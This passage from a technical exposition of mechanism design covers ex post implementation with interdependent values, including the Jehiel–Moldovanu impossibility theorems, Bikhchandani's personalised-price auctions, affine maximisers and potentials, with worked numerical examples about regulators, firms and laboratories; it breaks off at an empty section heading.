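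With three bidders the second-price auction can fail. In another example from Dasgupta and Maskin, the values are

$$v_1 = s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_3 , \qquad v_2 = s_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_3 , \qquad v_3 = s_3 .$$

If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 1, the first bidder should win when $s_3$ is just below 1 and the second when it is just above. But neither bidder can see $s_3$, so they cannot adjust their bids to it. Dasgupta and Maskin solve this by letting each bidder submit a schedule of what it would bid for every possible combination of the others' values. The auctioneer then finds values that are consistent with all the schedules.

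Even when honesty is an equilibrium, it may not be the only one. Chung and Ely (2019) point out that efficient mechanisms for interdependent values usually have many other ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient. These mechanisms are therefore less robust than VCG is under private values.

### The best rule that remains

The theorem does not establish how close a designer can come to efficiency when agents have several results. It also applies only to decision rules that maximize total value, and many other rules are implementable under the Bayes-Nash standard.

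The best available rule is fairly easy to find if each agent cares about only two outcomes, such as winning and losing. In the licence auction, the designer cannot tell apart firms with the same $g$, so the most it can do is give the licence to the firm with the higher expected value, given $g_1$ and $g_2$. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that their auction does this when the expected values satisfy single crossing.

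Suppose $p$ and $c$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A firm's $c$ is then half its $g$ on average, so the expected values are $g_1 + g_2/2$ and $g_2 + g_1/2$. Single crossing holds, and the firm with the higher $g$ should win. An ordinary second-price auction produces this outcome, with each firm bidding $1.5g$. The firm with the smaller private advantage $p$ wins a quarter of the time, usually when the two firms' advantages are close. The winner's $p$ averages 0.617, compared with 0.667 under the efficient rule and 0.5 under a lottery, so the auction achieves 70% of the possible improvement over a lottery.

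When three or more outcomes matter to an agent, this shortcut is generally unavailable. Each pair of alternatives has its own summary of the agent's results, and the summaries for different pairs may be incompatible. The designer therefore has to search among all decision rules whose weighted probabilities form the gradient of a convex function. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this problem difficult and leave it for later work. The related problem of maximizing revenue from selling several objects leads to partial differential equations, and in their 2005 survey they doubt that it has a tractable general solution.

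## Any decision that depends on reports: the 2006 impossibility theorem

A designer who gives up on the most efficient decision still has many Bayes-Nash rules to choose from. But Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that usually no rule that uses the reports can meet the much stricter ex post standard.

Their theorem concerns environments with transfers and interdependent values in which at least two agents have signals of two or more dimensions. In generic environments of this kind, the only deterministic rules that a designer can implement ex post are constant ones, which choose the same alternative whatever the agents report. (A rule still counts as constant if it makes exceptions at the very edge of the range of signals, for instance when a test score is exactly 0 or 1.)

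The theorem on efficient decisions required only one agent with two results, but it covered a single rule and assumed independent signals. The 2006 theorem covers every deterministic rule. It also holds for any correlation between the signals, because the ex post inequality does not involve probabilities. But it requires two agents, because a regulator facing a single firm can implement any cut-off in the firm's own value by charging a fee. With two firms, one decision has to satisfy both firms' incentives at once.

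### One boundary for two firms

Suppose firms 1 and 2 have each run several tests, and a regulator must choose between alternatives A and B. For any fixed report from firm 2, firm 1 faces just one price for each alternative, like the single firm applying for a licence. These prices can depend on firm 2's signal $s_2$ but not on firm 1's signal $s_1$.

Let $\mu_1(s_1, s_2)$ be the amount by which firm 1 values A above B, and let $\delta_1(s_2)$ be the extra amount it must pay for A. Firm 1 wants A if $\mu_1$ is greater than $\delta_1$ and B if it is smaller. Firm 2 compares $\mu_2(s_1, s_2)$ with $\delta_2(s_1)$ in the same way. Since there is only one decision, the firms must never want different alternatives. If the prices vary continuously, the firms must also be indifferent at exactly the same combinations of signals:

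$$\mu_1(s_1, s_2) - \delta_1(s_2) = 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \mu_2(s_1, s_2) - \delta_2(s_1) = 0 .$$

These combinations form the boundary between the region where the regulator chooses A and the region where it chooses B. Both expressions are zero on the boundary and positive on A's side. The gradient of each expression, which lists its slopes with respect to each test result, is perpendicular to the boundary and points into A's region, so the two gradients point in the same direction.

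Now consider only the slopes with respect to firm 1's results. The price $\delta_1(s_2)$ does not depend on these results, so it drops out. The price $\delta_2(s_1)$ does depend on them, and its slopes form a vector $y(s_1)$. At every point of the boundary, the vectors

$$\nabla_{s_1}\mu_1(s_1, s_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla_{s_1}\mu_2(s_1, s_2) - y(s_1)$$

must point in the same direction.

The difficulty is that $y$ cannot vary with $s_2$. If $s_1$ stays fixed and $s_2$ moves along the boundary, both valuation gradients generally change direction, but the regulator has only the fixed vector $y$ to keep them aligned. The direction of a gradient gives an exchange rate between firm 1's tests, which is how many points on one test make up for a point lost on the other. After the correction by $y$, both firms must apply the same exchange rate to firm 1's tests, whatever firm 2's own results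 are.

If each firm has only one result, the gradients are single numbers, so they are always parallel and only their signs have to agree. A small change in the valuations rarely makes the signs disagree.

### More equations than unknowns

Suppose each firm has two results. Two vectors in a plane are parallel if one equation holds. For a given $s_1$, the boundary is a curve of possible values of $s_2$, and the equation must hold at every point on the curve. The unknowns are the two numbers in $s_1$, the two numbers in $y$, and the price $\delta_2(s_1)$, which determines where the curve lies. Five unknowns can satisfy five equations, but the curve has infinitely many points, and each one adds an equation. The full proof must also cover prices that jump or have kinks.

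Jehiel and Moldovanu give a family of valuations in which a short calculation is enough. Suppose that the two firms have tested both designs for an industry standard, and that a design which works for one firm is worth more to it if it also works for the other. Firm 1's results are $x_A$ and $x_B$, and firm 2's are $z_A$ and $z_B$. The designs are worth

$$x_A(1 + b_A z_A) \;\text{ and }\; x_B(1 + b_B z_B) \;\text{ to firm 1}, \qquad z_A(1 + d_A x_A) \;\text{ and }\; z_B(1 + d_B x_B) \;\text{ to firm 2},$$

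where the $b$'s and $d$'s are positive numbers that everyone knows. The two vectors are then

$$\bigl(1 + b_A z_A,\; -(1 + b_B z_B)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \bigl(d_A z_A - y_A,\; -d_B z_B - y_B\bigr),$$

and they are parallel only if

$$(1 + b_A z_A)(d_B z_B + y_B) = (1 + b_B z_B)(d_A z_A - y_A) .$$

For fixed results of firm 1, the boundary is a straight line along which $z_A$ and $z_B$ rise together. Each side of the equation is therefore a quadratic function of $z_A$. The two sides can agree all along the line only if their squared terms match, which requires

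$$b_A d_B = b_B d_A .$$

The regulator cannot affect whether this equation holds, because it contains only the firms' own coefficients. If the coefficients were random draws from a continuous distribution, the equation would hold with probability zero.

It does hold if all four coefficients are 1. The regulator can then choose A whenever

$$x_A + z_A + x_A z_A \;>\; x_B + z_B + x_B z_B .$$

It pays firm 1 the amount $z_A$ if it chooses A and $z_B$ if it chooses B, and it pays firm 2 either $x_A$ or $x_B$. Each firm's payoff, including the transfer, then equals the side of the inequality that belongs to the chosen design. Both firms want the larger side, so both report honestly. (The rule is not quite efficient, since an efficient rule would count the products twice.)

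If $b_A$ rises from 1 to 1.01, the equation fails, and no transfers can implement this rule or any other non-constant deterministic rule.

### An object that must be sold

The second-price auction described earlier, in which the object is worth $p_i + c_i c_j$ to bidder $i$, comes from a note in which Jehiel and colleagues test the condition. Suppose that the seller cannot keep the object, so that the only alternatives are "bidder 1 gets it" and "bidder 2 gets it". The relative values of the former are

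$$\mu_1 = p_1 + c_1 c_2 , \qquad \mu_2 = -p_2 - c_1 c_2 .$$

The gradient of $\mu_1$ with respect to bidder 1's signal $(p_1, c_1)$ is $(1, c_2)$, and the corresponding shifted gradient of $\mu_2$ is $(-y_p, \, -c_2 - y_c)$. The two are parallel for a range of values of $c_2$ only if $y_p = 1$ and $y_c = 0$. But the shifted gradient is then $(-1, -c_2)$, which points in the opposite direction to the gradient of $\mu_1$.

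So in this case the equations have a solution, but the solution has the wrong sign. The prices it describes show what goes wrong. They offer each bidder the object for some constant $K$ minus the rival's $p$. Bidder 1 wants to buy when $p_1 + c_1 c_2$ exceeds $K - p_2$, or equivalently when

$$p_1 + p_2 + c_1 c_2 > K .$$

Bidder 2 wants to buy under the same condition, so both bidders want the object on one side of the boundary where they are indifferent, and neither wants it on the other. Prices that jump do not help either, because they would require the direction of $(1, c_2)$ to stay the same when bidder 2's signal changes slightly, and it does not. Bikhchandani does have a mechanism that works if the seller may keep the object.

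### When bidders see only the bids

The second-price auction still sells this object under the weaker posterior standard, provided that bids and nothing else become public. Let $m(b)$ be the average $c$ of a rival who bids $b$. In equilibrium, a bidder with $p$ and $c$ makes the bid $b$ that solves

$$b = p + c \, m(b) .$$

At this bid the bidder is indifferent between winning and losing a tie. All pairs $(p, c)$ that lead to the same bid lie on a straight line, so a published bid reveals the rival's line but not the rival's position on it. Over most of the range between 0.5 and 1, the lines are almost exactly parallel and $m$ is about 0.5, which gives the formula $p + c/2$ used earlier.

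After the auction, a bidder who sees a rival's bid of $y$ expects the object to be worth $p + c\,m(y)$. That value is more than $y$ if $y$ is below the bidder's own bid and less than $y$ if $y$ is above it. So winners are glad to pay the rival's bid, and losers would not have wanted to outbid it.

In the earlier example, a loser who learned the rival's full signal would have regretted its bid. A winner can also regret its bid. If the same bidder, with $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, beats a rival with $p = 0.85$ and $c = 0$, it pays 0.85. If it sees only the published bid, it has no regret, but if it also learned the rival's $c$, it would value the object at only 0.5.

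Jehiel and colleagues' formulas for the full range of bids are slightly wrong. They use the midpoint of each line as the rival's average $c$, which is exact only where neighbouring lines are parallel. At a bid of 0.2, the correct average is about 0.30, but the formulas give 0.32. The argument for posterior equilibrium still holds with the correct averages.

The authors expect that wherever a rule meets the Bayes-Nash standard but not the ex post one, there should similarly be a maximum amount of information that a mechanism can release without giving anyone regrets. What the designer publishes then becomes part of the design, along with the decision rule and the transfers.

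### Beliefs that the designer almost knows

A designer who roughly knows the agents' beliefs may need protection only against small errors in that knowledge, not against every possible belief. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012), in *Locally robust implementation and its limits*, require honesty to be optimal only for beliefs close to a known benchmark.

With one-dimensional signals, a rule that fails ex post can still work if honesty only has to be optimal for beliefs close to a given one. In one example from the literature, a project is worth $s_1(3s_2 - 1)$ to agent 1, who knows $s_1$, and the designer wants to go ahead when $s_1$ is above some cut-off. If $s_2$ is 0, a higher $s_1$ makes the project worse for agent 1, so no payments can make honesty optimal ex post. But if agent 1 believes that $s_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, a higher $s_1$ makes the project better on average.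 This remains true for all beliefs close to the uniform one, and suitable payments then make honesty optimal.

The impossibility returns when signals have two or more dimensions. The requirement that probabilities move in the right direction is an inequality, so if it holds on average with some slack, it still holds after a small change in beliefs. But path-independence, the condition from the mountain comparison, is an equality. Suppose it holds on average under the benchmark belief, and the agent then shifts a little probability to one particular value of $s_2$. The equality still holds on average only if it also holds at that value. Since the designer has to allow for a shift to any value, path-independence must hold at every value, just as under the ex post standard.

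The authors prove this for two agents, two alternatives and bilinear valuations, which are linear in each agent's signal when the other's is held fixed. If the agents are firms with two results each, each firm's value has a table of four coefficients that describe how firm 1's results interact with firm 2's. The two tables would have to be proportional, which requires the coefficients to satisfy three equations.

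### Lotteries

The 2006 theorem covers only deterministic rules, but the 2012 theorem extends to lotteries between two alternatives. A firm that can influence the probability of A faces a price for increasing it. This price, per unit of probability, must equal the amount by which the firm values A above B at the probability that an honest report produces. So, given the other firm's signal, all of a firm's signals that lead to, say, a 30% chance of A must give A the same value relative to B. These signals replace the boundary in the earlier argument, and the condition on the gradients follows as before.

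This argument assumes that the probability varies smoothly and responds to both firms' results everywhere. The paper also covers rules that jump between a few fixed probabilities, and it shows separately that rules that depend on only one agent's report generically fail too. Its model does not include lotteries over three or more alternatives.

### Money and smoothness

The assumption that money simply adds to the value of an alternative is a poor approximation when payments are large and firms are short of cash, as some bidders were in American spectrum auctions. *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions* (Hashimoto 2008) drops this assumption and also allows utility functions with kinks. The 2006 theorem does not settle this case, because it covers only a negligible part of Hashimoto's class of utility functions.

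Hashimoto approximates each utility function by one made of flat pieces and adds a small term that rotates one agent's indifference line whenever the other's signal changes. With these functions, only constant rules are possible. Hashimoto then extends the impossibility to almost all continuous utility functions, provided that some change in an agent's own signal always makes one alternative more attractive. With more than two agents, one can fix the signals of all but two and apply the same result.

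Requiring honesty for fewer signals does not help either. Even if honesty must be optimal only within a small region of signals, and agents there can report only signals from that region, the rule must generically be constant within the region.

### Results that come in steps

Continuous signals matter more. If the firms in the earlier example with two designs, where $b_A = 1.01$ and the other coefficients equal 1, know their results only to one decimal place, both sides of the regulator's inequality are multiples of 0.01. The change in $b_A$ adds at most 0.01 to firm 1's payoff from design A, never enough to make it prefer A when the other side is larger. If the regulator breaks ties in favour of A, the old rule and payments work exactly.

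Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, find a similar difference between discrete and continuous signals in decisions without payments. They compare a discrete set of signals to a low-resolution picture of a continuous one, in which indifference curves that would cross at full resolution can coincide.

This slack requires the firm's own knowledge of its results to be coarse. The regulator cannot create it by asking for rounded figures, because if the firm knows its exact results, a rule based on rounded reports is still a rule about the exact results, and the theorem applies to it. Coarse knowledge may be realistic for a test that an outsider scores as pass or fail, but less so for one that leaves the firm with detailed logs.

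### Whether "generic" means typical

For valuations with a finite list of coefficients, "generic" again means that the exceptions have probability zero. But the set of all smooth valuation functions has infinitely many dimensions and no natural uniform distribution, so mathematicians use substitutes. Hashimoto uses a topological definition, in which the exceptions must be covered by countably many sets, each so thin that it fills no region, even approximately. Other definitions extend the idea of probability zero. The 2006 theorem holds under both kinds, which matters because they can disagree even for sets of ordinary numbers.

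Neither kind measures how often a case occurs in practice. Private values are an exception in this sense, because almost any random change to the valuations would make each agent's value depend slightly on the others' signals. Yet economists routinely assume private values, often with good reason, and VCG works for them. The 2012 paper acknowledges that the 2006 theorem's definition of genericity excludes several interesting settings.

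The theorem also does not measure how badly a rule fails. If $b_A$ were 1.01 and results were known exactly, the regulator could keep the payments designed for a coefficient of 1. Firm 1 would gain at most 0.01 by lying, while each design can be worth about 2 to it, and it would have a reason to lie only when the two sides of the inequality were within 0.01 of each other. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011) show that, in a broad class of similar cases, a designer can get almost efficient decisions whatever the agents believe, as long as each agent's value does not depend too strongly on the others' signals. The decisions may vary slightly with those beliefs. For a regulator that can tolerate small errors, getting almost efficient decisions matters more than the failure of exact honesty.

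Bikhchandani raises a different objection, that ordinary sales do not meet the 2006 theorem's requirement that, for any two alternatives, at least two agents care which of them the designer chooses. If a seller can give an object to buyer 1, give it to buyer 2 or keep it, buyer 1 does not care whether buyer 2 gets it or nobody does. Only buyer 2's incentives then restrict the boundary between "buyer 2 gets it" and "nobody gets it", so there is no second gradient to align with buyer 2's. Such sales count as non-generic because a random change to the valuations would destroy buyer 1's indifference, but real buyers may well be indifferent in this way. A safety standard that binds a whole industry will usually meet the theorem's requirement.

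## Goods that matter only to their holder, and values that add up

The 2006 theorem does not apply to the sale of an object if the seller may keep it and buyers care only about whether they get it themselves. Truthful rules that use reports are then easy to find. For example, the seller can offer the object to one buyer at a fixed price and never sell it to anyone else. Bikhchandani constructs a more useful mechanism, in which any buyer can win and the object never goes to a buyer who values it less than a rival does.

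### Personalised prices

With two buyers, the seller uses each buyer's report to set a price for the other. A buyer gets the object if its value to that buyer, calculated from both reports, is above the buyer's price. A buyer who does not get it pays nothing. Buyers cannot influence their own prices, so they have no reason to lie. The difficulty is setting prices at which the buyers never both want the object.

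Suppose again that the object is worth $p_i + c_i c_j$ to buyer $i$ and that all results lie between 0 and 1. Buyer 2 has $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$. Buyer 1 might have any of these results:

| Buyer 1's $p$ | Buyer 1's $c$ | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The three rows lie on one of buyer 1's indifference curves, a set of results for which the object is worth the same to buyer 1, with buyer 2's results held fixed. Buyer 1 ranks all offers the same way everywhere on the curve. A mechanism that sells to buyer 1 in the first two rows therefore also has to sell to buyer 1 in the third, where buyer 2 values the object more. To avoid that mistake, the seller must turn buyer 1 away in all three rows.

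The same problem arises on every curve up to the one where the object is worth 0.9 to buyer 1. On that curve, the results most favourable to buyer 2 are $p = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, which make the object worth 0.9 to buyer 2 as well. At every point on the higher curves, buyer 1 has the higher value. Bikhchandani calls the curve at 0.9 pivotal and sets buyer 1's price at 0.9. In general, buyer 2's value $p_2 + c_1 c_2$ is at most $p_2 + c_2$, so buyer 1's price is $p_2 + c_2$. Buyer 2's price is $p_1 + c_1$.

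For other valuations, the construction needs a generalised single-crossing assumption. If some of buyer $i$'s results improve from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ and none gets worse, the object's value must rise at least as much for buyer $i$ as for the rival:

$$v_i(s_i', s_j) - v_i(s_i, s_j) \;\geq\; v_j(s_i', s_j) - v_j(s_i, s_j) .$$

This holds in the example, because a higher $c_1$ adds the same amount to both values and a higher $p_1$ benefits only buyer 1. When each buyer has a single result, an indifference curve is a point, the two values are equal at the pivotal point, and the mechanism is efficient. With several results, the assumption guarantees a truthful mechanism but not an efficient one.

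If buyer 1 has $(p, c) = (0.9, 0.5)$ and buyer 2 has $(0.3, 0.4)$, buyer 1 values the object at 1.1 and buys it for 0.7. Buyer 2 values it at 0.5 and faces a price of 1.4. If the results are instead $(0.6, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.4)$, buyer 1 values the object at 0.8 and faces a price of 0.9, while buyer 2 values it at 0.7 and faces a price of 1.1. Nobody buys the object in this case, although both buyers value it.

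### The cost of leaving the object unsold

In this mechanism, buyer 1 buys when $p_1 - p_2$ exceeds $c_2(1 - c_1)$, and buyer 2 buys when $p_2 - p_1$ exceeds $c_1(1 - c_2)$. Otherwise the seller keeps the object, which creates a buffer between the two buyers' winning regions. This buffer makes honesty possible. The winning regions touch only where $p_1 = p_2$ and the two $c$'s are both 0 or both 1, so there is no wide boundary on which both buyers would have to be indifferent.

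Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the rule as "very inefficient". If all four results are independent and uniform, the object goes unsold 39% of the time, and the sale creates an average value of 0.60. Giving the object to buyer 1 without asking any questions would create 0.75.

Bikhchandani also gives a mechanism with lower prices, in which buyer $i$ pays $p_j + c_j^2$. Both buyers would want the object only if

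$$p_1 - p_2 > c_2^2 - c_1 c_2 \quad \text{and} \quad p_2 - p_1 > c_1^2 - c_1 c_2 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > (c_1 - c_2)^2$, which is impossible. At these prices, buyer 1 in the second example above gets the object for 0.66. However, the object sometimes goes to the buyer who values it less. With results of $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$, it is worth 0.66 to buyer 1 and 0.56 to buyer 2, but buyer 2 gets it for 0.54 because buyer 1's price is 1.04.

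| Rule | Object unsold | Lower-value buyer wins | Average value created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule (not implementable) | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Price $p_j + c_j^2$ | 12% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Always buyer 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Price $p_j + c_j$ | 39% | 0% | 0.60 |

No ex post mechanism can do better than the lower prices for some results without doing worse for others. Bikhchandani proves that any mechanism that improves on the higher prices in this way must sometimes sell to the lower-value buyer, so a seller who wants to prevent resale may still prefer the higher prices.

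The construction extends to more than two buyers, where each buyer's price depends on the reports of all the others. It also extends to several objects if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The seller lets each buyer choose its favourite bundle at its personalised prices. A buyer includes an object only if it values that object alone at more than the price it faces, and the prices ensure that at most one buyer does. If objects are worth more together, two buyers may choose the same one.

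### When results only add up

In the example, the product $c_1 c_2$ means that buyer 2's result changes how much buyer 1's own $c$ is worth to buyer 1. Truthful rules are easier to find if the results of different agents never interact in this way. Values are additively separable if, for every alternative $k$,

$$v_i(k, s) = f_i(k, s_i) + h_i(k, s_{-i}) .$$

The first part depends only on the agent's own results, and the second only on the others' results. The exchange rate between an agent's own tests therefore stays the same whatever the others have found, which removes the obstacle behind the 2006 theorem. Agents can care what others receive, and no alternative has to serve as a buffer.

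Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2008), in *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials*, show that a designer can implement any rule that chooses the alternative with the highest

$$\sum_i \alpha_i f_i(k, s_i) + \lambda_k ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive. Economists call such a rule an affine maximiser. The weights determine how much each agent's own part counts, and $\lambda_k$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for alternative $k$. If the rule chooses $k$, agent $i$ receives

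$$t_i = -h_i(k, s_{-i}) + \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j f_j(k, s_j) + \lambda_k\Bigr] .$$

(The formula in the paper omits $\lambda_k$, but it is needed for honesty unless the bonuses are all equal.) The first term cancels the part of agent $i$'s value that depends on the others' results. The remainder is the sum that the rule maximises, divided by $\alpha_i$, so the agent prefers the alternative that the rule chooses.

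VCG payments include the parts $h_j$ of the others' values, which depend on agent $i$'s own report. These transfers leave those parts out, so the agent cannot manipulate the transfers. But the decision then ignores what an agent's results mean for other people. In the example of the firm with a useful but harmful product, the rule counts the firm's own part, $p - 0.2h$, but not the public's share of the harm.

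The two designs for an industry standard show how much this can matter. Each firm values design A at the sum of both firms' results for A, and values design B at its own result for B. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the first firm's results and $z_A$ and $z_B$ the second's. The efficient rule chooses A when $2(x_A + z_A)$ exceeds $x_B + z_B$. With equal weights, an affine maximiser chooses A when

$$x_A + z_A + \lambda > x_B + z_B ,$$

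so it counts the results for A only once.

If the results are uniform and $\lambda$ is zero, the total value averages 1.85. The regulator would get 2 by always choosing A. The best bonus for A is 2/3, which raises the average to 2.05, compared with 2.06 under the efficient rule. The first firm then receives 2/3 if the regulator chooses A and $z_B$ if it chooses B, and the second firm receives 2/3 or $x_B$ in the same cases. The regulator needs to know the distribution of results to find the best bonus, but the firms report honestly whatever the distribution is.

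If the congruence condition held, some affine maximiser would be fully efficient, but the condition fails in this example.

Separability can also help with private goods. In the licence auction where each firm's value is $p_i + c_i + c_j$, the part that depends on the firm's own results is $g_i = p_i + c_i$. If the first firm's price is $g_2 + c_2$ and the second's is $g_1 + c_1$, the firm with the higher $g$ always buys. The second-price auction has the same outcome, but here honesty is optimal ex post. If results are uniformly distributed, the mechanism built on pivotal curves would leave this licence unsold two thirds of the time.

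### Other rules for separable values

When values are separable, the designer can always calculate $h_i$ from the other agents' reports and deduct it. Jehiel and colleagues use this to show that exactly the same rules are implementable as if each agent valued only its own part, which would make values private. They can then apply a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved for private values in 1979. If there are at least three alternatives and an agent's own parts can take any combination of values, however large or small, then every implementable deterministic rule that sometimes chooses each alternative is an affine maximiser.

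Test scores with a fixed minimum and maximum do not meet this assumption, and neither does a simple choice between granting and refusing. Other truthful rules can exist in those cases. For example, a regulator choosing between two standards could adopt the new one only if each firm's own part favours it by at least 0.3.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) uses separability to sell several goods even when single crossing fails. Each buyer has one signal for each bundle of goods. Higher signals never lower anyone's value, and an increase in another buyer's signal adds less to a buyer's value when the remaining signals are high. The auctioneer randomly assigns each buyer to one of two groups, and one group gets nothing. The auctioneer uses that group's reports to help estimate what the goods are worth to each potential winner in the other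 group. When estimating one potential winner's value, the auctioneer treats the other potential winners' signals as zero, so none of them can affect the estimate.

On average, an estimate is at least half the true value, and each buyer has a 50% chance of being a potential winner. The auction therefore achieves at least a quarter of the maximum total value on average, whatever the distribution of signals. Each winner pays a VCG price based on the estimates, plus the value that the zeros left out. If values were not separable, this last amount would depend on the winner's own report.

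Eden and colleagues also prove that no truthful auction can guarantee more than half of the maximum. Suppose only buyer 1 knows which of two situations holds. In the first, an object is worth 1 to buyer 1 and nothing to buyer 2. In the second, it is worth slightly more than 1 to buyer 1 and vastly more to buyer 2. For buyer 1 to have no reason to lie, he must win at least as often in the second situation as in the first. So the buyer who values the object more cannot have a greater than 50% chance of winning in both situations.

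### Potentials

Some values that are not separable also allow truthful rules. Jehiel and colleagues look for a cardinal potential, a number $P_k(s)$ for each alternative $k$ such that, with suitable transfers, every agent's payoff is proportional to it. All agents then rank the alternatives by their potential, so they still agree on what to choose if the first choice falls through before the decision takes effect. Under private values, the total value is a potential, and under separable values, any positively weighted sum of the own parts is one.

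A potential exists exactly when there are positive weights $\alpha_i$ for which, for every alternative and every two agents $i$ and $j$,

$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial s_i \, \partial s_j} = \alpha_j \frac{\partial^2 v_j}{\partial s_i \, \partial s_j} .$$

If the signals are lists, the equation must hold for each pair of results, one from each agent. The cross-derivatives measure how strongly the two agents' results interact. Separable values have no interactions, so both sides are zero. The equation can also hold when results interact, if the interaction matters equally to both agents, up to a constant factor.

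The last section's example with two designs had values of $x_A(1 + b_A z_A)$ and $z_A(1 + d_A x_A)$ for design A, and similar ones for B. The condition here is

$$\alpha_1 b_A = \alpha_2 d_A \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_1 b_B = \alpha_2 d_B .$$

Suitable weights exist only if $b_A d_B = b_B d_A$, the same equation as in the gradient argument. For example, if $b_A = b_B = 2$ and $d_A = d_B = 1$, the regulator can choose the design $k$ with the higher $x_k + 2z_k + 2x_k z_k$.

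For almost all values that have a potential, when signals have two or more dimensions, the designer can choose only the constant added to each $P_k$. All other implementable deterministic rules ignore the reports. Separable values are an exception, because the designer can also choose the weights. The object worth $p_i + c_i c_j$ has no potential, because the interaction $c_i c_j$ matters only to the buyer who gets the object.

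### Two competing licensees

Firms that compete in the same market do not fit Bikhchandani's model, because a licence for one hurts the other. Suppose a regulator nevertheless sells a single licence at the prices $p_j + c_j$. Firm 1 has $(p, c) = (0.3, 0.4)$ and firm 2 has $(0.9, 0.5)$. If both are honest, firm 2 values the licence at 1.1 and buys it for 0.7. But if firm 1 would lose customers to firm 2, it can block the sale by reporting a $p$ of 0.9 instead of 0.3. Firm 2's price then rises to 1.3 and nobody gets the licence. The lie costs firm 1 nothing, because its price is 1.4 and its reported value is only 1.1.

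The regulator can solve this problem if it can calculate firm 1's loss without relying on firm 1, either because the loss is a known sum or because it depends only on firm 2's results. It then pays firm 1 that amount whenever it licenses firm 2, so firm 1 no longer cares whether firm 2 gets the licence. If the loss depends on firm 1's own results, firm 1 can inflate its compensation by misreporting them. If the loss is small and the regulator pays no compensation, firm 1 has little to gain from lying, because it can gain at most the loss it avoids. Bikhchandani also notes that mechanisms can still be approximately truthful when preferences depart slightly from selfishness.

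Separability permits such losses, but competition usually makes results interact. A firm gains more from low costs, for example, if its rival's costs are high. Suppose each firm privately knows its fixed cost $F_i$ and its cost per unit $c_i$, which is between 0 and 0.5. The regulator can license either firm or both. If it licenses both, they learn each other's costs and choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. In the standard model of such a market, firm 1's profit is

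$$\left(\frac{1 - 2c_1 + c_2}{3}\right)^2 - F_1 .$$

Squaring the bracket produces a term in $c_1 c_2$, so values are not separable. But this term has the same coefficient, $-4/9$, in both firms' profits, so a potential exists. For licensing both firms, it can be

$$P_{\text{both}} = \text{total surplus} - \frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{6} ,$$

where total surplus is the two firms' profits plus consumer surplus. For licensing one firm, the potential is that firm's monopoly profit plus a constant, which can stand in for the average consumer surplus under monopoly.

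This rule is fairly close to the efficient one, even though each firm has two private results. The subtracted term is at most 0.042, and the consumer surplus that the constant replaces ranges from 0.031 to 0.125. If the regulator licenses both firms, firm 1's transfer is $(1 - c_2)^2/3 - F_2$, which depends only on firm 2's report.

This solution depends on the shape of demand. If consumers instead spent a total of 1 on the product whatever its price, firm 1's profit before fixed costs would be $c_2^2/(c_1 + c_2)^2$. At unit costs of 0.1 for firm 1 and 0.3 for firm 2, the cross-derivative is positive for firm 1's profit and negative for firm 2's. No positive weights can make the two cross-derivatives equal, so this market has no potential. A truthful rule may still exist, but the regulator has no general method for finding one.

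## Collective decisions without payments

Committees and standards bodies usually decide by vote and rarely charge or pay members according to what they report. The 2006 theorem allows payments and applies only if at least two agents have signals of two or more dimensions. Feng and colleagues show that without payments, unless the members' preferences take a special form, the only deterministic ex post rules are constant ones, even when each member has just one test result.

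### A safe and a risky option

Suppose two laboratories must jointly keep an existing safety protocol, S, or adopt a new one, R. S is worth 0 to both. Each lab has privately tried out R, with a result $s_i$ between −1 and 1, and R is worth

$$\mu_i(s) = s_i + \beta s_j$$

to lab $i$. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other lab's result matters.

Let $\beta$ be 0.5. The labs may both want R, both want S, or disagree in one of two ways, so the square of possible results divides into four regions. An ex post rule must choose the same alternative throughout a region. Otherwise the region would contain two points that differ in only one lab's result but lead to different decisions. That lab would want the same alternative at both points but get it at only one, so at the other it could get that alternative by reporting its result from the first.

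The same reasoning links neighbouring regions:

| Lab 1's result | Lab 2's result | Value of R to lab 1 | Value of R to lab 2 | Lab 1 wants | Lab 2 wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 | R | R |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.25 | S | R |
| −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.05 | S | S |

Only lab 2's result changes between the top and middle rows, and lab 2 wants R in both. If the rule chose R in just one of them, lab 2 would always report the result that leads to R. The same reasoning applies to the middle and bottom rows, where only lab 1's result changes and lab 1 wants S in both. The rule must therefore make the same decision in all three rows, although both labs want R at the top and both want S at the bottom. Swapping the labs' results connects the remaining region, so the rule must choose R everywhere or S everywhere.

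Links like these exist for every $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. They require a change in one lab's result that alters the other lab's preference but not the first lab's. No such change is possible when $\beta$ is 0, because neither lab's result affects the other's preference, or when $\beta$ is 1, because the labs always agree.

As with the 2006 theorem, the incentive to lie can be tiny. If the labs adopt R whenever $s_1 + s_2$ is positive, a lab can gain at most $1 - \beta$ by lying.

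### The general condition

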